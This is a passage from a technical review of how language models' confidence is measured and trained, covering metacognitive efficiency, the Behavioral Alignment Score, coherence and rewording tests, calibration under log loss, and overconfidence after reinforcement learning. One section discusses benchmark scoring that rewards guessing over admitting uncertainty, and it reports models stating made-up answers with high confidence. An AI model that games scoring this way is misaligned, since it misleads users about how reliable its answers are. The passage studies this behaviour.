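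Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study choices between two alternatives, offers a way to separate the two. Suppose a model has to say whether a sentence is positive or negative. The theory assumes that each sentence produces a number on an internal scale. The numbers for positive sentences form one bell curve and those for negative sentences form another of the same width, centred lower down. The model answers "positive" when the number is above some cut-off. Task skill, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

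d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model classifies as positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it classifies as positive. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% therefore has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2.

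Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer, which bases its confidence on all the evidence behind its choice, would need in order to produce the model's confidence ratings. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is called the M-ratio, or metacognitive efficiency. If meta-d′ is 1.5 and d′ is 2, the M-ratio is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means that the model's confidence uses all the evidence behind its choice.

AUROC has no such correction. According to the theory, an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 and no bias toward either answer gets 69% of its answers right and has an AUROC of about 0.66. With a d′ of 3, it gets 93% right and has an AUROC of about 0.90. Both observers have an M-ratio of 1, so the whole difference in AUROC comes from the task.

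*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) found the same effect in real models. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The models answered 10,000 or 20,000 items per task and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. M-ratios ranged from 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models' confidence ratings reflected much, but not all, of the evidence behind their choices.

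GPT-5's AUROC was 0.87 on sentiment, 0.73 on speech or writing and 0.77 on the missing "the", but its M-ratio hardly changed (0.86, 0.87 and 0.83). Someone using AUROC alone would conclude that GPT-5 was much better at spotting its mistakes on sentiment than on the other two tasks. The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders. DeepSeek on sentiment had a higher AUROC than Mistral on speech or writing (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). When Servajean and Servajean compared models on the same task, AUROC and the M-ratio mostly agreed. The M-ratio's correction for task skill matters most when that skill differs widely between the things being compared.

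Coarse ratings also lower AUROC. On the missing-"the" task, Mistral used essentially two of the five ratings, which created many ties, and its AUROC was 0.55. Its M-ratio was still 0.69, because the M-ratio calculation estimates and adjusts for where a model puts the boundaries between ratings.

The M-ratio also has weaknesses. It relies on the bell curves, and Servajean and Servajean cite recent work that disputes whether it is fully independent of task skill and of a general tendency to give high ratings. It also does not measure calibration. A model that gave 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one would separate them perfectly, but its percentages would be useless as probabilities.

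### Questions with more than two answers

Most questions people ask a language model have more than two possible answers, and d′ has no obvious meaning for these questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues against applying the method to them by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives. Both d′ and meta-d′ would then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio would be close to 1 almost by construction.

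Cacioli instead uses a measure from information theory, the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the confidence removes:

metacognitive information = I(correctness; confidence) ÷ H(correctness)

H is the entropy of correctness, the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before seeing its confidence. I is how much seeing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. Model X scores 0 and Model Y scores about 0.39.

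He tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 224,000 trials, using the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence. On TriviaQA, with sampling at temperature 1, the score ranged from 0.15 for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the most accurate model (62.7%), to 0.30 for Llama-3-8B-Base, the least accurate (47.8%). This pattern didn't hold on a second question set, where the ranking by score had no correlation with the ranking by accuracy. All four models had their lowest score on science and technology questions.

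The score did predict how much accuracy a user would gain by keeping only the more confident half of a model's answers. The gain was 26 points for Llama-3-8B-Base and 17 for Gemma-2, and ranking the four models by gain gave the same order as ranking them by score. However, four models is a small sample, and ranking by AUROC also gave that order.

This measure also can't replace the M-ratio, because dividing by the entropy corrects for the share of answers that are right but not for task skill. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would score about 0.06 and one with a d′ of 3 about 0.32, though both use all of their evidence.

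An earlier version of Cacioli's paper reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was. He withdrew that claim in July 2026 after checking the automated grader against human judgments. The grader had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mainly because it didn't recognise correct answers inside longer sentences. With corrected labels, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose by 13 points and its rank by score fell from first to third.

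### How the rating scale changes the result

The confidence a model states as a number also depends on which numbers the prompt allows. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions, and only 79% of those answers were right.

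All six models, and a seventh added as a check, had a higher M-ratio when they rated their confidence from 0 to 20 than on the usual scale from 0 to 100. The gain was small for GPT-5.2 (0.92 to 0.95) and larger for LLaMA-4-Maverick (0.82 to 0.89). A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and gave the lowest meta-d′ for every model. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 did more damage, because the models kept choosing numbers near 100 instead of using the whole new range. GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell to 0.69. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave a clearly out-of-range number 21% of the time, and most of its replies were still multiples of five.

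The preference for round numbers is visible in the replies. The advantage of the 0-to-20 scale is less certain, because Dai and Wang calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from confidence and correctness, a practice Cacioli objects to. Their ratios may partly reflect how the ratings cluster rather than how well they separate correct answers from wrong ones. The gain was the same at three sampling temperatures for GPT-5.2 and LLaMA-4-Maverick, so at least it doesn't come from always taking the most likely token.

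### What a user gains by acting on the confidence

A user who can accept or withhold an answer needs a confidence threshold, which should depend on how bad a mistake would be. The expert-checking example in the previous section led to a threshold of 90%. A student checking a trivia answer might accept 50%, and a doctor might want 99%. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) propose the Behavioral Alignment Score, which averages over all such users.

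For a user with threshold *t*, accepting a right answer earns 1 point, accepting a wrong one costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points, and withholding an answer earns 0. At a threshold of 50% a mistake costs 1 point, and at 90% it costs 9. These costs make it worthwhile to accept an answer exactly when its probability of being right is at least *t*. The user can't see that probability, so they accept whenever the model's confidence *s* is at least *t*. Averaging over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1 gives each answer a score of

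- *s*, if the answer is right
- *s* + ln(1 − *s*), if it is wrong

BAS is the average score over all answers. Its maximum is 1 and it has no minimum. A wrong answer scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%. It takes nearly four right answers at 99% to make up for one wrong answer at 99%.

If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model reports confidence *s*, the expected score is *s* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s*). This is highest when *s* equals *p*, so the model does best by reporting the true probability. Unlike ECE, the score also differs between Model X (about 0.34) and Model Y (about 0.50).

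Log loss, a standard score for probabilities, is also best when confidence equals the probability of being correct, but it treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. The penalty is −ln(*s*) for a right answer and −ln(1 − *s*) for a wrong one, so 1% confidence in a right answer is penalized as much as 99% confidence in a wrong one. Under BAS, 1% confidence in a right answer scores close to zero, because nearly every user would have withheld the answer. Wu and colleagues give an example with one right and one wrong answer, both held with the same confidence. At 99.9% confidence, log loss is 3.45 and BAS is −2.45. At 0.1%, log loss is still 3.45, but BAS is just above zero.

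They asked 12 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, to state a confidence with each answer on three tests. BAS for five of them shows the range:

| Model | Factual questions (SimpleQA) | Medical exam (MedQA) | Competition mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.48 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Grok-3 | −0.90 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | −1.30 | 0.70 | −5.06 |
| Mistral Medium | −1.26 | 0.57 | −1.42 |
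| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 | 0.57 | −3.81 |

A system that withheld every answer would have a BAS of 0. All 12 models scored below 0 on SimpleQA, so the average user would have done better to ignore them than to rely on their stated confidence. More accurate models tended to score higher, but GPT-4o was an exception on the mathematics test. It got 12% of the answers right and Mistral Small only 5%, yet GPT-4o's BAS was far lower (−5.06 against −1.68) because it stated such high confidence in its wrong answers.

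Models with similar ECEs can differ in how often they are wrong at high confidence. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same accuracy and ECE (0.68 and 0.69), but Llama 3.3 made many more mistakes at close to 100% confidence, and its BAS was much worse.

Asking each model for three candidate answers with probabilities, and keeping the most probable, raised Llama 3.3's score on SimpleQA from −2.97 to −0.25. Recalibration with isotonic regression raised it to 0.02. Llama 3.3 got 19% of the answers right, and a model with the same accuracy that gave every answer a confidence of 19% would also score 0.02. Recalibration therefore made the stated confidence no longer harmful, but not much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

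BAS also has practical drawbacks. A wrong answer at exactly 100% confidence would score minus infinity, so Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%, which limits the loss to about 8.2 points. With a cap of 99.9%, the same mistake would lose 5.9 points. The score of a model that often says 100% therefore depends partly on the cap the researchers chose. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which applies BAS to AI agents, warns that one failed attempt with near-certain confidence can dominate the result.

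Spreading the thresholds evenly is also a choice, and it gives half the weight to users who would accept an answer that is more likely wrong than right. Few hospitals would do so. Wu and colleagues offer a version that gives more weight to high thresholds, which lowers GPT-4o's score on the medical exam from 0.70 to 0.47. BAS and log loss were also highly correlated across the models and tests, because today's models are rarely underconfident. At present, the main advantage of BAS over log loss is that users can interpret its zero point.

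### Whether confidences obey the rules of probability

Suppose a model gives 80% to a claim and 40% to its negation. Someone who treated these as fair prices would pay 80 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the claim is true and 40 cents for one that pays $1 if it is false. Exactly one contract will pay, so they lose 20 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and it is possible only when the stated probabilities break the rules of probability. A calibration curve can't detect the problem because it never compares two answers.

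CoherenceBench, by Matta and colleagues, tests for failures of this kind in three areas: structural coherence, or whether confidence follows the rules of probability; faithfulness, roughly whether it reflects the model's own uncertainty; and usefulness to someone who relies on it. The most striking result comes from pairs of questions in which one is logically easier than the other. For example, anyone who knows the year a director was born also knows the decade, so confidence about the decade should be at least as high. On such pairs, the models gave the easier question lower confidence 31% of the time.

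Reinforcement learning from human feedback and written-out reasoning both improved usefulness but didn't restore coherence. Matta and colleagues then trained a model by penalising it whenever its confidences allowed a Dutch book. This improved structural coherence more than training on the Brier score did, including on kinds of question outside the training set. The penalty targets coherence, so this result alone doesn't show that the confidences became better at predicting correctness.

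Other researchers have tested particular rules:

- **Negation.** *JevBench* (2026) tests small models that give probabilities for yes-or-no and similar questions about a text. Of all its groups of tests, the one that asks whether the probabilities for a question and its negation sum to one had the lowest scores. No model got more than 32.5 there, although overall coherence scores ranged from 56.5 to 83.9.
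- **Several descriptions of one event.** If exactly one of three labels applies to a text, "not A" and "B or C" should get the same probability. *Beyond Calibration: Do a Typed-Decision Model's Probabilities Obey the Probability Axioms?* (2026) checks this, and also counts how often a claim and its negation both fall on the same side of 50%. A program that accepted anything above 50% would then accept both or reject both.
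- **Total probability.** The probability that a match starts late should equal the probability of rain times the probability of a late start if it rains, plus the same product for dry weather. *Latent Coherence* (2026) asks for these numbers separately and measures the gap. Some of the gap is noise that comes from the wording of the question, so the method estimates this noise and separates it from inconsistency that persists.

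Coherence tests need no answer key, so they are useful where nobody knows the right answer. Their results also give some indication of whether answers are correct. In all seven frontier models that *Latent Coherence* covers, large gaps were associated with inaccurate answers, but longer reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) also found that the coherence of a model's confidences correlates with the correctness of its answers. That paper warns against showing the model all the candidate answers at once instead of asking about each separately, because the model can then make its percentages add up to 100 by simple arithmetic.

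The main weakness of these tests is that a model can easily be coherent without knowing anything. A model that gave 50% to every claim would also give 50% to every negation, so the two would always sum to one. In *JevBench*, a baseline that ignored the text and spread its probability evenly scored 89.4 for coherence, higher than every real model, but its accuracy was no better than chance. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan describe a similar loophole in logical reasoning, where a model can avoid contradicting itself by committing to neither a claim nor its negation. Evaluations should therefore report accuracy alongside coherence.

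Hofweber and colleagues discuss a philosophical objection. People contradict one another, so the text models learn from is incoherent, and it isn't obvious why a model of that text should be any more coherent. This objection matters for whether a model counts as irrational, but it doesn't help a user who has to combine two of the model's percentages, because the Dutch book costs 20 cents whatever caused the incoherence.

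### Whether confidence holds when only the wording changes

A confidence in "Fincher" should stay put if someone rephrases the instructions or writes "David Fincher" instead, and it should usually change if the answer becomes "Tarantino". Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, turn this into three measurements:

- **Robustness** is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence when the instructions change but the answer stays the same.
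- **Stability** is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence across answers with the same meaning.
- **Sensitivity** is how much further apart confidences are for answers with different meanings than for answers with the same meaning.

A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows why ECE and AUROC aren't enough. They created 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each, and a confidence method that used the question's difficulty but ignored the answer. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC 0.83, which would look good in most papers. Its sensitivity was zero, because a right and a wrong answer to the same question always got the same confidence. The method measured query-level confidence, but its ECE and AUROC made it look like a good measure of response-level confidence.

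They then tested five methods on nine models, from OLMo-7B to GPT-4o, with 1,000 test questions from each of four factual question sets. The methods were token probability, token probability rescaled with Platt scaling, stated confidence, P(True), and a separate classifier trained to predict correctness. P(True) had the highest AUROC, but its results depended strongly on the wording of the prompt. The classifier had the best Brier score, and Platt scaling was among the top two on both Brier score and AUROC. However, the classifier and Platt scaling had lower sensitivity than picking confidences at random. Only P(True) and token probability had higher sensitivity than random picking.

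Confidence in the same answer can vary widely with wording. For one GPT-4o answer about a children's television series, P(True) ranged from 38% to 100% depending on the instructions, and stated confidence ranged from 5% to 95%. On a biology question whose answer was the ovary, token probability ranged from 44% to 80% across different ways of writing "ovary". GPT-4o stated 90% confidence for all of them, but 95% for a different answer, the Fallopian tube.

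Stated confidence was the least robust method overall, but its test was also harder. For the other methods, the researchers changed only phrases such as "answer the question" or "without explanation". For stated confidence, they also changed the scale from 0–1 to 0–10 or to phrases such as "almost certain", which Dai and Wang's results suggest is more than a change of wording.

The measurements can also be misleading. Halving every confidence would halve its standard deviation, which would improve measured robustness and stability without making the confidence more trustworthy. Sensitivity ignores direction, so the extra 5 points for the Fallopian tube count in the model's favour. It also penalises a method for giving Coppola and Tarantino the same low confidence, even though a good method should do that if both are clearly wrong. Like the coherence tests, these measurements don't require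 an answer key, but they do require judging which answers mean the same thing. GPT-4o made those judgements here, and it was also one of the models under test.

### Failures that calibration doesn't detect

| Test | Failure it detects | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-d′ and the M-ratio | Confidence that ignores part of the evidence behind the choice | 100% for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one |
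| Behavioral Alignment Score | A small number of near-certain mistakes that the average hides | Confidences that contradict each other on related questions |
| Coherence tests | Related probabilities that can't all be correct | 50% for every claim and every negation |
| Rewording tests | Confidence that follows the wording, or ignores the answer | Steady confidence that is higher for the wrong answer |

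## How training ties token probabilities to correctness

A good calibration curve shows that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but not why. Pre-training adjusts a network until it predicts text well, without ever marking an answer right or wrong. Base models, which have had no other training, still often give well-calibrated probabilities because of the score that pre-training minimizes.

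### Why predicting text rewards calibration

That score is the log loss, also called cross-entropy. It is −ln of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the training text. Suppose a passage appears 100 times, and one token follows it 80 times and another 20 times. If the model gives the common token a probability *q* and the rarer one the rest, its average loss is

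loss = −0.8 ln(*q*) − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*)

The slope of this loss, −0.8 ÷ *q* + 0.2 ÷ (1 − *q*), is zero at *q* = 0.8, where the loss is 0.50, compared with 0.64 at *q* = 0.95. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true frequency, and this holds for any number of possible tokens.

Most long passages appear only once, so a model can't learn their frequencies by counting. But the argument also works for groups of passages. Suppose that wherever the model gives its most likely token a probability of 90%, that token comes next only 80% of the time. Lowering those probabilities to 80%, and dividing the difference among the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities, would cut the average loss at those places by about 0.04. A large network can easily learn this correction, so training should make it.

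*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) applies the same reasoning to whole responses. Suppose we multiply the probability of every response above some probability threshold by a number *s*, then rescale all probabilities to add up to 1. At *s* = 1, the slope of the loss equals the model's total probability for the responses above the threshold minus their actual share of the text. If the model gives them 70% and they make up 60%, the slope is 0.1, and a slightly smaller *s* would lower the loss. The slope is zero only when the two figures agree, and then changing *s* can't lower the loss. This agreement is a weak form of calibration because it covers a single threshold. Even a model that had learned nothing about language would pass if it gave every possible string the same probability.

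Under this argument, training fits probabilities to the text, whether or not the text is true. If 70% of the passages about some myth repeat it, the loss is lowest when the model gives the myth a probability of 70%. Calibration also doesn't prevent mistakes. Kalai and colleagues prove that on facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, a calibrated base model has to make some things up. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors but predict text poorly.

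### From the probability of a string to the probability of a meaning

In multiple choice, one token is the whole answer, so calibrated token probabilities are close to what a user needs. This isn't true for open questions, because the same answer can be phrased in different ways. A model asked for the capital of France might begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The". Even if it predicted perfectly how often replies begin with "The", that probability wouldn't measure how likely it is to name the right city.

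In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) define calibration over the meanings of replies. They sample 50 replies to each question at temperature 1 and group those that give the same answer. The share of replies in the largest group is the semantic confidence, and the model counts as correct if that group's answer is right. The model is semantically calibrated if its accuracy matches its semantic confidence at every level. For example, it should be correct on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%.

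Confidence computed from agreement across samples relies on what Matta and colleagues call sampling faithfulness, which means that the spread of a model's answers matches its uncertainty. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training can produce this match.

Nakkiran and colleagues extend the easy correction from tokens to meanings. Suppose that on questions where a model gives 70% probability to its leading answer, counting all wordings, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every string that gives the leading answer by about 0.64, then rescaling so that all probabilities sum to 1. The leading answer would then have a total probability of 60% across all its wordings. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no correction of this kind would lower its loss.

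A model writes one token at a time, so it has to start correcting its probabilities at the first token. Suppose "Paris" is the leading answer to the France question. A response that begins with "Paris" will give that answer, so the probability of that token should fall by a seventh, say from 35% to 30%. The probability of "Rome" should rise by a third, from 3% to 4%. The probability of "The" should stay the same if starting with it leaves the chance of a Paris answer at 70%. To get these adjustments right, the network needs to represent, before it writes anything, how likely it is to end up with the leading answer and how each possible token would change that likelihood, but it doesn't need to know which answer is correct.

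The theory therefore predicts semantic calibration when training minimizes log loss, the questions resemble the training text, and the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. Researchers can test the last condition without an answer key. They can train a small add-on to the network, called a LoRA adapter, to produce the model's final answers directly, and measure how closely the adapter's distribution matches that of the model's actual answers.

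Only the equivalence has a full proof. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training leaves no easy correction undone, support this assumption with proofs of weaker claims, and call the whole chain a conjectured mechanism. It would explain why the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues measured in 2017 were overconfident. Developers of classifiers often continue training while the loss on new images rises, as long as accuracy doesn't fall, whereas developers of language models stop before the loss on new text rises.

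### Where semantic calibration holds and where it fails

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two math datasets, the grade-school GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. The models had to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for the math problems, after reasoning step by step.

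Base models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated in both formats. Size made little difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. More accurate models were no better calibrated. A small model that answers most SimpleQA questions incorrectly can be calibrated if its wrong answers vary enough to keep its semantic confidence low.

Base models departed from this pattern when they reasoned step by step on math. They became underconfident, because different lines of reasoning ended in different answers even when the most common answer was almost always right. This fits the theory, since a model that needs to work a problem out can't predict the result before it starts. The adapter test was also consistent with the theory. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, calibration error was high where the adapter failed to match the model's answers, which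 happened mainly with step-by-step reasoning but also when the smallest model answered in sentences.

The results cover four question sets, and each confidence takes 50 samples, which is a lot of computation in practice. Base models may also be miscalibrated on questions about common misconceptions. Nakkiran and colleagues note that this would be consistent with the theory, because the theory requires questions to resemble the training text and these don't.

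### What post-training changes

Some stages of post-training still use log loss. Supervised fine-tuning does, because it continues next-token prediction on example conversations. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead raises the probability of replies that raters preferred relative to replies they rejected. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and typically gives it 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

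This kind of reward has a different optimum from log loss. Suppose the evidence gives one answer a 60% chance of being correct and another a 40% chance. Log loss is lowest when the model assigns them exactly those probabilities. But a model that samples its answers in those proportions averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points, while one that always gives the more likely answer averages 0.60. Training on the reward therefore pushes the probability of the more likely answer toward 100%, even though that answer is right only 60% of the time.

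The best-known evidence is a pair of charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The charts compare the model's probabilities for the answer options A to D with its accuracy. The base model was well calibrated, but it was less so after reinforcement learning.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B to see how each training stage affects calibration. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were both better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO, as the theory predicts. Many of the post-trained models they tested were overconfident, but those that reasoned step by step on GSM8K were underconfident.

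*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows Mistral and Llama models from base model through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR. Their probabilities became sharper at every stage, and DPO and RLVR multiplied the number of confident errors by up to 13.7. The paper confirms the sharpening on the first token alone, because chat models write longer replies than base models, which can distort averages over a reply. But a count of confident errors does not measure calibration, because a model that is confident more often will make more of them even if its confidence is accurate.

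### Graders that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to how developers score models. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, then even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that guesses whenever it is unsure would therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits its uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of scoring. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score chat replies against a rubric. It gives some credit for "I don't know", but may score that answer below a reply with a made-up fact.

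*Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement between its answers was a good sign of uncertainty, but no single answer showed any.

To fix this, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in the question, such as 75%, and penalizing mistakes by the same formula as the Behavioral Alignment Score. Answering then raises the expected score only when the probability of being correct is above the target. With a 75% target, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). Kalai and colleagues want such targets in the main benchmarks, because one more specialized test of made-up answers would have little influence while dozens of others reward guessing.

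The incentive is real, because RLVR usually uses the same right-or-wrong score as its reward. It is less clear how much of today's overconfidence the incentive explains, since the paper doesn't train a model under the new scoring. The paper's argument is also about whether to answer, so a model could guess on every question and still have token probabilities that could be used to tell which answers are guesses.

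### Rewarding an accurate percentage

Developers can also have the model state a percentage and reward it for accuracy. Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states a confidence *q*. The expected Brier penalty, the squared difference between *q* and the outcome, is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, so the model scores best when *q* = *p*. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

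The Brier penalty is not safe as the only reward, however. At *q* = *p* what remains is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong. A model could avoid all penalties by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close this loophole by adding a point for a right answer. The expected reward becomes

*p* − (*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

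The average score is still highest when the stated confidence *q* equals the answer's chance of being correct, *p*. That highest score is *p*², so the model now also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, the average score is 0.64 if the model states 80% and 0.60 if it states 100%. For an answer with a 30% chance, the average score is 0.09 if the model states 30% and −0.40 if it states 100%.

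Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it fails here because its penalty has no upper limit. If a model gets one point for a correct answer, minus the log loss of its stated confidence, an absurd answer at 0% confidence scores 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An honest answer scores higher than the absurd one only when its chance of being right exceeds about 65%.

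Damani and colleagues used their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. These questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model often lacked evidence. They tested the model's stated confidence on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
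|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The RLVR model's ECE of 0.37 equals its error rate, and its AUROC is at chance. A model with the same accuracy that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same figures. The RLVR model has a lower ECE than the base model on HotpotQA only because it gets more answers right.

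RLCR nearly eliminates the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowers accuracy by about one point. A model with the same accuracy that assigned 62% confidence to every answer would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.235, compared with RLCR's 0.21. Most of the improvement therefore comes from matching average confidence to accuracy, and less from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On the other six datasets, the ECE is still high, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradict each other.

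RLCR's reward improves calibration more than the written reasoning about uncertainty does. Without that reasoning, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, while asking the RLVR model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34. On math problems, a second network trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67), but this approach requires running two large models.

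### Training the confidence token itself

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gets a similar effect without reinforcement learning. The model answers a question and then writes a whole number from 0 to 100 as its confidence. Before picking the number, it assigns a probability to each of the 101 options. The method computes the Brier penalty for each option, averages the penalties weighted by these probabilities, and adjusts the network to reduce the average. By the same algebra as before, the expected penalty is lowest when all the probability goes to the number closest to the true chance of being right. Training requires only a record of whether each answer was correct, not a target percentage.

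Li and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which took four minutes on four graphics processors, and tested on HotpotQA and four other datasets. Averaged over all five, ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral-8B, and from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen2.5-7B. AUROC rose to between 0.67 and 0.69 for all three models.

The theorem describes the best possible outcome, which a short training run will not reach. Qwen2.5-7B fell far short of it. Even on HotpotQA, its ECE was still 0.42 after training, and on GSM8K it stayed at 0.13. On StrategyQA, a set of questions with unstated reasoning steps, Ministral-8B's confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

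Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to state a confidence for answers written by GPT-4o. Its percentages were better calibrated than GPT-4o's own, with an average ECE of 0.10 against 0.16. Llama has no access to GPT-4o's activations, so it must have relied on the question and the text of the answer. A model trained to rate its own answers could do the same, so a good score would not show that its stated confidence reflects its internal evidence. A later section covers how a model produces the number it states.

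### Why the last token of a reasoning model is almost always confident

Reasoning models write out a long trace before they answer, and this changes what the probability of the answer token measures. That probability depends on all the text so far, including the trace. If the trace ends with "so the total is 42", the model will give "42" close to 100% whether or not 42 is right. The probability of the answer given only the question is an average over all the traces the model might have written:

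P(answer | question) = Σ P(trace | question) × P(answer | question, trace)

Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning traces lead to the answer 42 and 40% lead to 36. Its semantic confidence in 42 is then 60%. But in any single run, the model writes one trace and then assigns about 99% probability to the answer that trace reached. The final token's probability therefore doesn't reflect the uncertainty over which trace the model would write.

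*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) measured, at each step of a reasoning trace, the model's confidence in its eventual answer. For the open model gpt-oss-20b on competition math, this confidence clustered near 0 and 1. In most traces, a single sentence took the model from having no answer to having its final one. This often happened well before the end, after 43 to 68% of the trace for gpt-oss-20b and 13 to 23% for gemma-4-26B-A4B-it.

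Repetition alone can produce this certainty. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. It had a model reason and answer, then do so again with its earlier work still in its context. After one round, the probability of the model's answer rose to nearly 100%, but accuracy didn't improve. Reasoning traces that mentioned the predicted answer more often also led to higher final probabilities, even when the answer was wrong. The trace didn't need to contain the exact words of the answer, as long as the reasoning was leading toward that answer.

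Probabilities saturated near 100% can still rank answers if correct answers tend to get slightly higher ones. Damani and colleagues found this on HotpotQA, where the RLVR model's answer probability had an ECE of 0.36 but an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of any signal they tested. Rescaling could make such a signal useful. On math problems, where the answer depends more on the working, its AUROC was only 0.52, which means it ranked answers almost at random, and rescaling can't fix that.

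One way to avoid saturation is to stop the reasoning early and read the answer logits before the trace has determined the answer, as a later section describes. Another is to sample many traces and count how often each answer appears, as Nakkiran and colleagues do, but this multiplies an already long computation.

### Reading confidence from the trace

A method that takes less compute is to combine the probabilities of all the tokens in a single trace, which can be done in several ways. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models* found that patterns across the whole trace gave more reliable confidence estimates on math problems than individual tokens did.

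*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) scores each position in a reasoning trace by averaging −ln of the probabilities of the most likely tokens there. A higher score means more confidence, because when one token has most of the probability, the others have low probabilities and therefore large −ln values. For example, two tokens at 99% and 1% give a score of 2.3, while two at 50% give 0.7. Traces that reached the right answer tended to have higher average scores.

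An average can hide a few doubtful steps among thousands of routine words. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) therefore uses only the least probable tokens, by default the lowest 10%, to pick out a model's most confident traces and judge their reasoning. Using the full average instead produced almost identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.98. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains a predictor on the whole sequence of confidence scores. The predictor receives neither the question nor the text of the trace, so any success must come from how confidence rises and falls.

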